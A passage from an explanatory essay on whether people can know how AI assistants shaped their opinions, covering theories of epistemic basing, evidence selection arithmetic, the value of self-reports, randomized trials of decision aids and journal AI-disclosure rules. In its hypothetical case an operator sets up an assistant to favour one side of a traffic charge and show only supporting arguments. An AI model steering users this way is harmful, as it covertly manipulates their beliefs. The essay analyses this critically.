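Another possibility is that a conversation gives people a chance to argue. After the stronger warning, participants wrote more and disputed more of what ChatGPT said, but weren't noticeably more dismissive. They seem to have resisted its arguments as they read them, so they didn't have to estimate the effect afterwards and correct for it. When an assistant finishes people's sentences, they have no one to argue with, and its words become part of their own text. If they then infer their opinion from what they have written, as Williams-Ceci suggested they might, a warning about the assistant would direct their attention to the wrong source of influence.

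The two results may also differ less than they seem to. If the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point, as in the first autocomplete experiment, warnings that reduced this shift by 28% would have made a difference of only about 0.13 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison, with twice as many participants, could estimate the effect of their stronger warning only to within 0.17 points either way. The autocomplete warnings could therefore have reduced the shift by a similar proportion without the researchers being able to detect it.

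One experiment could help decide between these explanations by randomly assigning people to a conversation or an autocomplete assistant on the same topic, and to a partisan warning, a general warning or no warning. If motive is what matters, the partisan warning should reduce the influence of both systems. If people need an opponent to argue with, it should reduce the influence of the conversation only.

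## Whether a belief is still justified when its source is unknown

If Ines can't tell what the assistant did to her opinion, and can't reliably undo it, perhaps she should trust the opinion less. One argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who can't tell what a belief of theirs rests on can't tell whether it rests on anything that bears on its truth.
2. Someone in that position shouldn't hold the belief with full confidence.
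3. People whose reasoning an external system has shaped are often in that position.
4. So they should often lower their confidence in what they have concluded.

A belief is justified, roughly, when a person has good enough grounds to hold it. A justified belief can still be false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified.

The argument concludes only that people should be less confident, but its first two premises also apply to beliefs that have nothing to do with software, such as the belief that tigers are native to Asia. Most people hold that belief without remembering how they learned it. It would be unreasonable for them to start doubting it, so at least one of the two premises needs to be revised.

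### Having a good reason and believing for it

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and so have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A because of that evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes for one. Philosophers say that both students have justification for the belief, but that only Anna's belief is justified. According to *Two Legacies of Goldman's Epistemology*, all later theorists have accepted that having justification for a belief is not enough to make the belief justified.

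If someone asked Barry why he expects an A, he would probably mention his marks. The marks do give him a good reason, so his answer would not distinguish him from Anna. The difference would appear only if he lost that reason. If the university announced that it had mixed up the marks, Anna would stop expecting an A, while Barry might go on expecting one.

People can also believe things for bad reasons or for none. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Bobby thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because of a fortune cookie, and Jessie has groundless beliefs caused by a brain lesion. The first premise raises the worry that Ines could be in Barry's or Jessie's position while believing she is in Anna's.

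Whether she could make that mistake depends on what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason (the basing relation). *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) distinguishes four kinds of account of this relation. The last column of the table below applies them to Ines.

| Account | Her belief rests on cleaner air if | Could she sincerely be wrong about this? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | the thought of cleaner air causes her belief in the right way | Yes |
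| Dispositional | she would tend to revise or drop the belief if she lost that reason | Yes, though losing the reason would test it |
| Doxastic | cleaner air seems to her a good reason for the belief | Hardly |
| By her answers | she would offer cleaner air in defence of the belief if asked | Only by mispredicting her own answer |

On the last two accounts, the first premise has little force against Ines, because she can easily tell what seems to her a good reason. But these accounts make it too easy for a belief to rest on a reason. Barry's marks seem to him a good reason to expect an A, and he would cite them if asked, so neither account distinguishes him from Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another counterexample to the doxastic account. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. The leader tells him that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good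 reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is raining still doesn't rest on his belief in God.

Marshall Swain proposed a looser causal account, on which a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Ines's belief could then rest on the argument in a suggestion even if the polished wording won her over, as long as the argument would have convinced her anyway. Joseph Tolliver replied with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length with a ruler and calculates from it how long each swing takes. She could have worked out the length from the time of the swing, so Swain's account seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the time, even though she got the length by measuring it. Similarly, an argument that would have convinced Ines may not be what convinced her.

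The causal and dispositional accounts fit these cases better, and both allow Ines to be wrong about what her belief rests on. Jonathan Schaffer imagines an extreme version of this error. Unlike Descartes's demon, which makes a person's beliefs false, Schaffer's "debasing demon" can leave the beliefs true and the person's reasons good. It instead makes the beliefs rest on something worthless, without the person noticing. Nobody can rule out such a demon. So if "can't tell" in the first premise means "can't rule out every alternative", the argument implies that everyone, not just people like Ines, should lower their confidence in everything.

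### A good source that the believer cannot trace

On a more ordinary reading of "can't tell", the first premise confuses not knowing which source a belief rests on with not knowing whether that source is any good. Suppose Ines finds a departure time in her notebook. She knows that she copies times only from the bus company's website or the display at the stop, but she has forgotten which she used this time. She can't tell what her belief about the bus rests on, but she knows it is something that bears on the belief's truth. Memory in general may work like this. The Stanford entry suggests that someone who has forgotten how they learned about tigers could reason that they feel sure of what they believe, and that such feelings have been reliable in the past. The first premise is therefore false as a general claim, and holds only when the possible sources include bad ones and the person can't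 tell the good from the bad.

Some philosophers also reject the second premise, because they think a good source can justify a belief even if the person knows nothing about the source. This is part of a disagreement between internalists and externalists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, internalists hold that only factors internal to the person determine whether a belief is justified, and externalists hold that other factors matter too. The best-known externalists are reliabilists. The simplest version of their view, which the same encyclopedia calls process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, reliabilism is attractive partly because reliability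 can be understood without relying on ideas such as evidence or knowledge.

Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, used forgotten evidence to argue for externalism. In his example, Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of the New York Times. A year later, she still believes broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, although she no longer has the evidence.

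According to a Harvard University lecture handout (2025), internalists can reply that Sally still vividly recalls the fact and feels confident about it, and that she may also believe her memory is generally reliable. Goldman responds by imagining someone who learned the same thing from a disreputable source, then forgot the source, and is now in exactly the same state of mind as Sally. If only the state of mind mattered, the two beliefs would be equally justified, and Goldman thinks they aren't.

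An internalist could accept that they are equally justified. The second person has no reason to distrust her memory, so it seems harsh to call her unreasonable, even if she was unlucky in what she read. Both sides can agree that neither person is doing anything wrong now and that only one had a good source. They disagree about which of these facts should determine whether we call a belief "justified".

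If reliabilists are right, a person who used a careful, unbiased assistant may have a justified opinion without being able to trace any of its steps, and the second premise is false of that person. But Ines can't cite the theory to show that her own belief is justified, because she can't tell by introspection whether she is like Sally or like the person with the disreputable source.

Laurence BonJour's example of Norman suggests that a reliable source may not be enough to justify a belief. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he or anyone else has this power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour intended the case as a counterexample to reliabilism, because it seems unreasonable for Norman to believe something that merely popped into his head. Sally is better placed because she has years of experience of her memory being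 right. Someone trying a new assistant is closer to Norman, but becomes more like Sally after often checking its claims and finding them accurate.

The reply from reliabilism also doesn't combine easily with the doxastic account of basing. The Stanford entry on basing points out that if a reason only has to seem good to the person, a belief can rest on a good reason without having been caused in the right way. Reliabilists hold that being caused in the right way is what justifies a belief, so anyone defending Ines has to choose between these two defences.

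### When an origin gives a reason for doubt

The philosopher G. A. Cohen knew where one of his beliefs had come from, and it still bothered him. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that are true because of how the world is. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. O. Quine taught, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too.

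Cohen argued that many beliefs people owe to their upbringing or education are irrational, because those who hold them can see that their grounds are no better than those of people with a different upbringing. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, objects that the argument confuses what started a belief with what sustains it. Cohen had studied articles for and against Quine and concluded that Quine was wrong. In Boot's view, that conclusion now sustains Cohen's belief, and he could have reached the opposite one. After reading Hume, Kant gave up views he had grown up with.

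This is a fair reply to anyone who says that Cohen believed in the distinction only because of Oxford. But the Harvard students had read the same articles and drawn the opposite conclusion, so the reading can't explain the difference between the two groups. Presumably their teachers had also influenced which arguments they found convincing. Boot himself accepts that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect on their beliefs. If Ines reviews her reasons for supporting the charge, she will likewise use a sense of what matters that the assistant may have helped to form.

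Ronald Dworkin thought such discoveries shouldn't trouble anyone. If Cohen had good reasons for his belief, he still has them, and he can count himself lucky that his education led him to the right view. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that Dworkin's position would let people ignore even overwhelming evidence that they had gone wrong. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should plainly doubt it, even though facts about hypnotists have no bearing on Maine's geography.

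White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which both explains his belief and gives his grounds for it. Explanations are troubling when they give a cause but no grounds. According to Vavova, White thinks that even these have no sceptical force of their own, and that when they seem to, the doubt comes from something else, usually disagreement. To test this, White imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that any it did have would reject the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the worry comes from knowing that able philosophers can make a strong case for the other side, which is again a worry about disagreement.

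Vavova answers that disagreement and a suspicious origin are different problems that often occur together. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree with it, but people who learned about the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt it. She says the origin of a belief matters if it is evidence of error.

She illustrates this with an invented experiment. A person who knows nothing about pet therapy watches a short video, reads some data, and leaves convinced that it works. The experimenters then write to say that half of the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them read the data as supporting a particular conclusion. They won't say who was in which half. The participant can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it does, so luckily I wasn't in that half." One of the experimenters could say that she herself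 was lucky not to have seen such cues, because the mere possibility that someone had influenced her this way is no more worrying than the possibility that she is a brain in a vat, whereas the participant has learned that such influence is a real probability in her own case.

Vavova puts that probability at 50%. It should be higher, since the participant also knows the data convinced her. Suppose the data convinced everyone who saw the cues and 40% of those who didn't. Out of 200 participants, half of whom saw the cues, 140 would share her opinion. Of those 140, 100 would have seen the cues, so the probability that she saw them is about 71%. For the same reason, finding a possibly biased assistant's conclusion convincing is some evidence that the assistant was biased.

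Vavova concludes from such cases that people must revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that neither the reason nor any reply to it can rely on the belief or the arguments for it. "Mistaken" includes being irrational or unreliable as well as believing something false. She contrasts this rule with a stricter one, on which people must revise unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. The stricter rule leads to general scepticism, because nobody has independent reason to think they aren't a brain in a vat.

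The second premise of the argument about Ines resembles the stricter rule. Under that premise, people should lower their confidence in a belief if they can't show that it rests on something good, even if nothing suggests that it rests on something bad. That explains why the premise seems absurd when applied to tigers. Under Vavova's rule, people need evidence of a problem before they have to lower their confidence.

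Vavova thinks Cohen had such evidence. He thought Harvard was as good a place to learn philosophy as Oxford, and students at one of the two had been getting the answer wrong, so he had to take seriously that it might be his own group. But if he had known, say, that Quine was extraordinarily charismatic and that his Oxford teachers were dull, he could have suspected that charisma had swayed the Harvard students, without relying on his own view of the distinction.

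Before Ines knows who set up her assistant, she may have little reason to doubt her opinion of the charge in particular. Once she learns that the operator set it up to favour the charge, she has a good reason to doubt it. She can't dismiss that reason by saying that the charge is a good idea and the operator happened to pick the right side. She could reasonably point out that the operator is a public health body whose advice on traffic has usually proved right, if that is true, because this doesn't depend on her opinion of the charge.

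Some philosophers think that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. If the evidence on the charge is like that, Ines might say that she could rationally have decided for or against it. But as Vavova points out, people can still violate their own standards. Ines has done so if she normally gives great weight to what a policy costs poorer people and the assistant led her to forget about it.

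Vavova gives no formula for how far a person should revise, because that depends on how likely the influence is, how strong it was and in which direction it shifted the belief. Sometimes nobody can know enough to correct for it. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, discusses a religious believer who learns that her faith is due to her upbringing, and argues that such information can by itself reduce the justification for a belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in "gray cases", where learning about a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, the person has a practical reason to address the worry. Ines, for example, could look up what opponents of the charge say.

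These repairs also change what the third premise has to establish. The experiments with AI systems show that people often don't notice how a system has changed their judgement. But failing to notice an influence doesn't give them reason to think it led to a mistake, and the accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's study improved people's estimates. The experiments give users reason for doubt only when combined with information about the system, such as how often assistants of that kind are biased. The repaired argument supports only the conclusion that people should lower their confidence when they have good independent reason to think a system misled them, by an amount that depends on how good the reason is.

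### Answering by thinking about the question

Ines might object that she doesn't need to investigate her own history to explain why she supports the charge. When someone asks her why, she thinks about air and traffic.

Richard Moran defends this way of answering in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you look at the world rather than examine your mind, and you consider the same things as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Moran argues that this makes sense because a belief is a person's own answer to a question, which they settle by weighing the reasons. A person therefore has an authority over their beliefs that no outsider has, because they are the one who makes up their mind, not because they have a better view of what goes on inside it. The same applies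 to reasons. When Ines says that she believes it because of the children, she commits herself to that reason, as someone does when they take a position in a debate.

This seems to give Ines a way around the first premise, because she needn't discover what her belief rests on if she can settle it by thinking the question through again. But Moran says explicitly that this method assumes a person's conclusion determines what they believe. If Ines's belief would stay the same whatever she concluded, she would learn from her thinking what she ought to believe, but not what she does believe or why.

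In *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Quassim Cassam argues that people are often less rational than the ideal thinkers philosophers tend to imagine. They hold on to beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless, and wishes and habits influence what they believe. In his essay *Bad Thinkers* (2015), he describes Oliver, who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. Oliver can give reasons based on how the towers fell, but Cassam thinks Oliver's character explains the belief better. Oliver is gullible and careless about evidence, and other people are more likely to see this than he is.

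If Barry considers whether he will get an A, he will think of his marks and conclude that he will. Moran's method lets him correctly say what he believes and give a reason he endorses, but he still won't find out that his hope sustains the belief. The method is therefore a good way for people to find out which reasons they endorse, but Cassam is right that it can't be relied on to reveal why they hold a belief. A person's authority about which reasons they endorse also doesn't extend to whether an assistant influenced them.

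Some philosophers think psychologists should take even confabulated reasons more seriously. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015), Constantine Sandis argues that psychologists conflate the considerations people act on with the other factors that move them. People often know which considerations they acted on but not why those considerations struck them as reasons. This fits Ines if the fumes near schools convinced her and she doesn't realise that the assistant drew her attention to them. It doesn't fit the people in the park who defended ratings they had never given, because they can't have acted on the considerations they mentioned.

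In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015), Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin argue that when people describe their own minds, they also regulate what they will think and do next. On this view, even a confabulated reason, though a bad description of the past, can be a commitment the person goes on to keep. If Ines names cleaner air as her reason, she owes it to her listeners to reconsider if a study finds that the charge wouldn't clean the air. If she would reconsider, the reason has become her own, wherever it came from. This is close to the dispositional account of basing, so a belief that began as Barry's did could become like Anna's.

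No experiment described so far tests whether this happens. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments still leaned towards an altered answer a week after accepting it, so they had partly adopted the new opinion. To find out whether they had also adopted their reasons for it, the researchers would have had to refute those reasons and see whether the opinion changed.

Sophie Keeling, in *Confabulation and Rational Obligations for Self-Knowledge* (2018), proposes that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to be able to explain their attitudes by their reasons. She takes this to support the idea that people have a special authority over why they hold their attitudes. Her proposal may explain why so few participants in these experiments say that they don't know. But people can have an obligation to know their reasons and still not know them.

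### True arguments for one side only

None of these replies covers an assistant that shows Ines only true arguments, all on one side. Suppose she reads, checks and understands three of them, and comes to support the charge. "These arguments convinced me" is then true. Her belief is based on them under any of the four accounts of basing, and they bear on whether the charge is a good idea, so the first premise does not apply to her. But her statement leaves out that someone chose the arguments because of the side they support.

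A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that ten equally important facts bear on the charge. If the charge is a good idea, seven of the ten favour it, and if it is a bad idea, only four do. Ines knows this and starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. She then learns three of the facts, all of which favour the charge.

If the three facts were a random draw from the ten, the probability that all three would favour the charge is:

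Good idea: 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 0.292

Bad idea: 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 = 0.033

The first is 8.75 times the second, so she should now be about 90% confident that the charge is a good idea (8.75 ÷ 9.75).

If the assistant picked only favourable facts, it would have found three whether the idea was good or bad. The probability of her seeing three favourable facts is then 1 in both cases, so her confidence should stay at 50%. The facts are still true, but they no longer help her tell a good idea from a bad one.

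Suppose she doesn't know which kind of assistant she has and initially thinks a biased one and a random one are equally likely. Averaging the probabilities for the two kinds gives 0.646 if the charge is a good idea and 0.517 if it is a bad one, so her confidence that it is a good idea should be about 56%. An even chance of bias removes most of the value of the evidence, partly because three favourable facts in a row are a sign of bias and should raise her probability that the assistant is biased from 50% to about 86%.

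Selected evidence can still be informative. If the biased assistant had presented a fifth favourable fact, Ines could have been certain that the charge was a good idea, because a bad idea would have had only four. A valid mathematical proof is just as good if the person presenting it has an interest in the result. Selection weakens evidence when the conclusion depends on the balance of many considerations, as it does with most policies, and the selector could have found plenty to say for either side. Real questions don't come with a known number of equally important facts, so nobody could calculate an exact figure for Ines.

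An internalist can say that Ines's high confidence is justified before she learns about the selection, provided she had good reason to assume that the suggestions were a fair sample. Reliabilists have a harder time because they must first decide which process formed her belief. Careful reasoning from true facts is usually reliable, but adopting the view of an assistant whose operator chose its side in advance is only as reliable as the operator. Both descriptions fit what Ines did, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem.

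Once she learns about the selection, Vavova's rule gives the right result, because the operator's instructions are an independent reason to think her evidence was misleading. Boot's distinction doesn't help her keep her confidence, because the arguments she saw still sustain her belief and the problem is the ones she never saw. Moran's method wouldn't have alerted her to the problem. Each time she reconsiders the question, she will consider the same three facts and reach the same answer, and she may become surer of it.

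She could learn more from one fact drawn at random from the seven she hasn't seen than from the three that convinced her, because nobody would have picked it for its side. Four of the seven favour the charge if it is a good idea, and only one does if it is a bad one. Her confidence should therefore rise from 50% to 80% if the fact she draws favours the charge, and fall to about 33% if it counts against it.

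## How much a self-report is worth as evidence, and how to check it

Ines's answer about the assistant is itself evidence, and a listener can weigh it with the same arithmetic. Here, how much to trust a report means how far it should change the listener's belief, which is a separate question from whether the report is honest. If Ines would have denied the assistant's influence whether or not it had influenced her, her denial should change nobody's mind, even though she means it.

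### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a self-report is the probability that someone would give the report if it were true, divided by the probability that they would give it if it were false. After hearing the report, a listener multiplies their earlier odds that it is true by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

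The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues supplies both probabilities for ideas that people had written up unaided a week earlier. When the idea was their own, they said so 92.4% of the time. When it was the chatbot's, they still called it their own 62.3% of the time. The ratio for "it was mine" is therefore

0.924 ÷ 0.623 = 1.48.

If half of the ideas came from AI, the listener's odds that an idea was the speaker's own rise from even to 1.48 to 1, or from a 50% chance to about 60%.

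People said "the AI gave it to me" 37.7% of the time when it was true and 7.6% of the time when it wasn't:

0.377 ÷ 0.076 = 4.96.

With the same starting odds, this answer is right about 83% of the time.

"It was mine" and "the AI gave it to me" differ so much as evidence because people who had written the sentence themselves usually assumed, if they couldn't remember, that the idea was theirs too. "It was mine" therefore mixes real memories with assumptions. People seldom said "the AI gave it to me" without remembering something, so that answer is rarer but stronger evidence.

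The starting share matters as much as the ratio.

| Share of ideas from AI | Chance the idea is the speaker's after "it was mine" | Chance it is the AI's after "the AI gave it to me" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% (up from 80%) | 55% (up from 20%) |
| 50% | 60% (up from 50%) | 83% (up from 50%) |
| 80% | 27% (up from 20%) | 95% (up from 80%) |

When someone who takes a fifth of their ideas from AI says an idea is their own, they are right 86% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 80% a listener would get by crediting them with every idea without asking. If the person takes four fifths of their ideas from AI, an idea they say is their own is still more likely to have come from the AI.

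When the chatbot had written the sentence, the pattern reversed. "The idea was mine" had a ratio of 3.1, and "the idea was the AI's" had a ratio of 2.2. In both situations, the answer that went against what the text suggested was more informative. Answers about who had written the sentence were usually more informative than answers about the idea, with ratios of about 4 to 9 compared with about 1.5 to 5.

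These ratios are averages over many people and ideas, and they apply only to sentences that participants remembered working on. Participants also had to choose between "on my own" and "with AI support". If "I don't know" had been an option, some participants who were guessing would probably have chosen it, and the remaining answers would have been stronger evidence.

### Which reports deserve more weight

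Nobody can calculate an exact ratio for a claim about influence, because experiments don't reveal which individuals the system influenced. But they can set a limit. In the invented group where 60% of users and 40% of the control group agreed with the assistant's side, at least 20% of users must have moved towards it. Only 5% of users admitted any influence. If exactly 20% moved, at least 15 of those 20 percentage points denied it, so the probability of a denial from someone who had moved was at least 75%. The probability of a denial from anyone else can't exceed 100%, so the ratio for "it didn't influence me" is at most

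1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33.

When nearly everyone denies being influenced, one person's denial is weak evidence. If the assistant persuaded 20% of people, a denial could raise the probability that it didn't persuade the speaker from 80% to 84% at most. If it persuaded more than 20%, that maximum would be lower.

The table applies the evidence so far to the four claims that Ines might be making.

| Claim | What her report is worth | How to check it |
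|---|---|---|
| Reason: "Cleaner air is a good reason for the charge" | A great deal, as a statement of what she finds convincing | Hardly necessary, though refuting the reason would test whether her belief depends on it |
| Weight: "Health mattered more to me than cost" | A fair amount, if she could see each factor and answers soon afterwards | Compare it with many of her choices |
| Origin: "I thought of that myself" | A fair amount for wording, little for an idea she has reworked | Consult a log |
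| Influence: "The assistant didn't affect my opinion" | Little | Withhold or vary the assistant's help at random |

Delay makes reports that depend on memory, such as those about origin and weight, less reliable. Asking sooner improves reports about influence much less, because people who never noticed an influence can't report it even a minute later. Zindulka and colleagues tested only one interval, so their results don't show how quickly the ratio for "it was mine" falls towards 1.

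The wording of the question matters too. "What would you think of the charge today if you had written the essay alone?" is harder to answer than "Did the assistant affect you?", but the answer is easier to interpret. An "I don't know" option lets Ines avoid inventing an answer.

Whether a person could see an influence matters most when they deny that it affected them. If Ines saw the assistant make a point about schools, she can consider whether it changed her mind. She can't do this for an argument the assistant left out. She would deny that the omission affected her whether or not it had, so her denial is almost no evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

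### Recording an opinion first

The simplest check is to have people record their judgement before the system can affect it. If Ines had rated her support for the charge at 50 out of 100 before opening the editor, and at 62 afterwards, nobody would have to rely on her memory of her earlier view. The ratings would show a 12-point change, but not whether the assistant caused it. Thinking about traffic for half an hour might have had the same effect, so researchers also need a group that writes without the assistant. Stating an opinion can also make people stick to it, so recording it first may reduce the change that researchers are trying to measure.

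This works better for professionals who decide one case after another. A doctor could enter a diagnosis, look at the system's suggestion, and then confirm or change the entry. Only moments pass between the two steps, so the suggestion is the most likely cause of any change. But the system may already have influenced the first entry. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people learned the algorithm's bias from earlier trials, and their first estimates became biased in the same way. A doctor's first diagnosis might similarly reflect hundreds of earlier suggestions. She might also take less care over it if she knows a suggestion is coming.

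### Keeping logs

A log can settle most questions about who produced a piece of text, but it can't show what the writer would have typed without the system's help, and it misses whatever happens outside the software. Zindulka and colleagues, for instance, recorded when participants switched to another window but not what they did there. If someone reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and retypes it, the log will record the text as their own typing.

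Even an incomplete log can help a listener interpret a report, because it suggests how often the person's points come from an assistant. If the log shows that Ines took half the points in her last ten essays from an assistant, her claim that a point was her own should persuade a listener less than the same claim from someone who rarely used one.

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that teachers and reviewers ask for revision histories along with the finished work. They also suggest that writers note where their ideas came from, as well as which passages the AI generated. They advise against demanding certainty, since no record can show everything AI contributed to someone's thinking.

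### Withholding the system at random

An organisation can test whether a system influences a particular professional by hiding the system's advice in some cases chosen at random. Suppose Marek assesses insurance claims with software that recommends paying or refusing each one. He says the recommendation never changes his decision. For his next 400 claims, the software produces a recommendation for each one but shows him only half of them, chosen at random.

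| | Marek's decision matched the recommendation | It didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| 200 claims where he saw it | 170 (85%) | 30 |
| 200 claims where he didn't | 144 (72%) | 56 |

Marek's statement that the recommendation never changes his decision is almost certainly false, although he would have agreed with most of the recommendations anyway. The 13-point difference means that he would have decided differently without the recommendation in at least 13% of the claims where he saw it, or about 26 claims. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

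Nobody can say which 26 claims these were. Between 26 and 56 of Marek's 170 matching decisions depended on the recommendation, by the method used earlier for groups of people, so the chance that any one of them did is between 15% and 33%. The check also needs many cases. With 40 claims instead of 400 and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −12 to 38 percentage points, and his employer would learn almost nothing from it.

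*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person may leave on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or must deposit money (cash bail). A tool called the Public Safety Assessment calculates risk scores from the person's age and criminal history, and another formula turns these into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even.

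*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from its counts.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

With the printout, the judge was more lenient when the tool recommended leniency and stricter when it recommended cash bail. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail (the bottom row) was about the same with and without the printout and doesn't show the tool's influence. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. This 5.6-point rise had a standard error of 2.0 points, so the true rise was probably between about 2 and 10 points.

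These are interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. They also found that seeing the recommendation didn't detectably make the judge's decisions more or less accurate. Randomly withholding advice can show that it changed decisions, but someone still has to find out how those cases turned out to judge whether the change was an improvement.

The method assumes that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in another. Imai and colleagues think this is reasonable for their data, partly because they counted only each person's first arrest, and they report supporting evidence. In other settings, a professional may learn what the system tends to recommend and follow that pattern even when the advice is hidden. Decisions made with and without the advice would then be more alike, and the comparison would underestimate the system's influence.

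### Varying the advice

Marek might also work differently when he sees no recommendation, perhaps by reading the file more carefully. An organisation can avoid this problem by always showing advice but varying what it recommends. Suppose Marek assesses 100 borderline claims, and the software recommends payment for a random half and refusal for the rest. If he pays 33 of the 50 recommended for payment and 21 of the 50 recommended for refusal, advice to pay rather than refuse raised his payment rate by 24 percentage points, give or take about 19.

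Deliberately bad advice on a real claim could cost someone money. Safer test cases include claims that have already been settled and new claims on which two reasonable versions of the software disagree. But Marek may behave differently if he knows a claim is already settled, and results from borderline claims don't show how far he would follow the advice on clear ones.

Neither method can test Ines individually, because she forms her opinion of the charge only once. Researchers could give one group of people an assistant with the same bias as hers and another group an assistant with the opposite bias, then compare the groups' opinions. This would show how easily such an assistant sways people like her, and a listener could use the results to decide how much weight to give her denial.

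Comparing a person's report with outsiders' accounts of the same choices shows whether the report contains anything the outsiders couldn't work out. If outsiders describe Marek's reasoning as well as he does, his employer learns nothing more by asking him. Marek and the outsiders could all be wrong, so the employer also needs an independent estimate of what affected his decisions.

### What journals ask authors to disclose

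Medical journals rely on authors' own accounts of their AI use. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI and, if so, to describe how in both the cover letter and the article. Failure to disclose can count as misconduct. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that users should name the tool and its purpose. Editors should also ask authors about their AI use, but ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns that authors may not disclose it even when asked.

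Published articles suggest that a paper's silence about AI is weak evidence that it was written without AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Yet only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. If a fifth of those papers used AI, about 99.5% of that fifth didn't disclose it, and silence should raise a reader's confidence that a paper was written without AI only from 80% to 80.1%. Some authors may have disclosed their AI use in a cover letter to the editor, which readers never see. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, reports that the share of papers with a disclosure rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

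A missing disclosure is more informative where most authors disclose. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, contained a disclosure statement, as did 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. But 95 of the ICLR submissions used the same statement word for word, which said that AI had helped with the writing and that the research ideas were the authors' own. This may be true of most of them, but authors who copy a standard statement would probably use it whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence about any one paper.

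Unlike participants in a memory experiment, authors also have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which introduces a form to help authors write AI-use statements, notes that authors worry about how their AI use will come across. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 members of the public trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student.

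Concealment makes denials less informative, but admissions can remain as informative as before. Suppose that half of the people who would have said "the AI gave it to me" say "it was mine" instead. People then claim 96.2% of their own ideas and 81.2% of the AI's. This makes them 1.19 times as likely to claim an idea that is theirs as one that is the AI's, down from 1.48. If an idea is equally likely to have come from either, the claim is right only 54% of the time. True and false admissions both become half as common, so an admission is still 4.96 times as likely when the idea came from the AI as when it was the person's own. An editor can therefore give an admission much more weight than a denial.

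Mirończuk mainly objects that even a complete and honest disclosure records only that an author used a model, not how its output shaped the author's judgement. He proposes asking whether the author can understand, justify and defend each claim, and testing this in practice by checking whether they can reconstruct the reasoning. This would matter most when a model's output had helped decide something substantive, such as which hypothesis to test or which sources to believe. It matters less for formatting or language editing.

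His test has the advantage of relying on people's reasons, which they can report well, instead of on what influenced them, which they can't. It would catch an author who had pasted in an argument without understanding it, but not one whom a model had steered with a one-sided selection of good sources, because that author could defend every claim in the paper. People can also fluently defend an opinion they didn't hold a few minutes earlier, as the people in the park did when they defended their reversed answers.

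### What courts ask lawyers to certify

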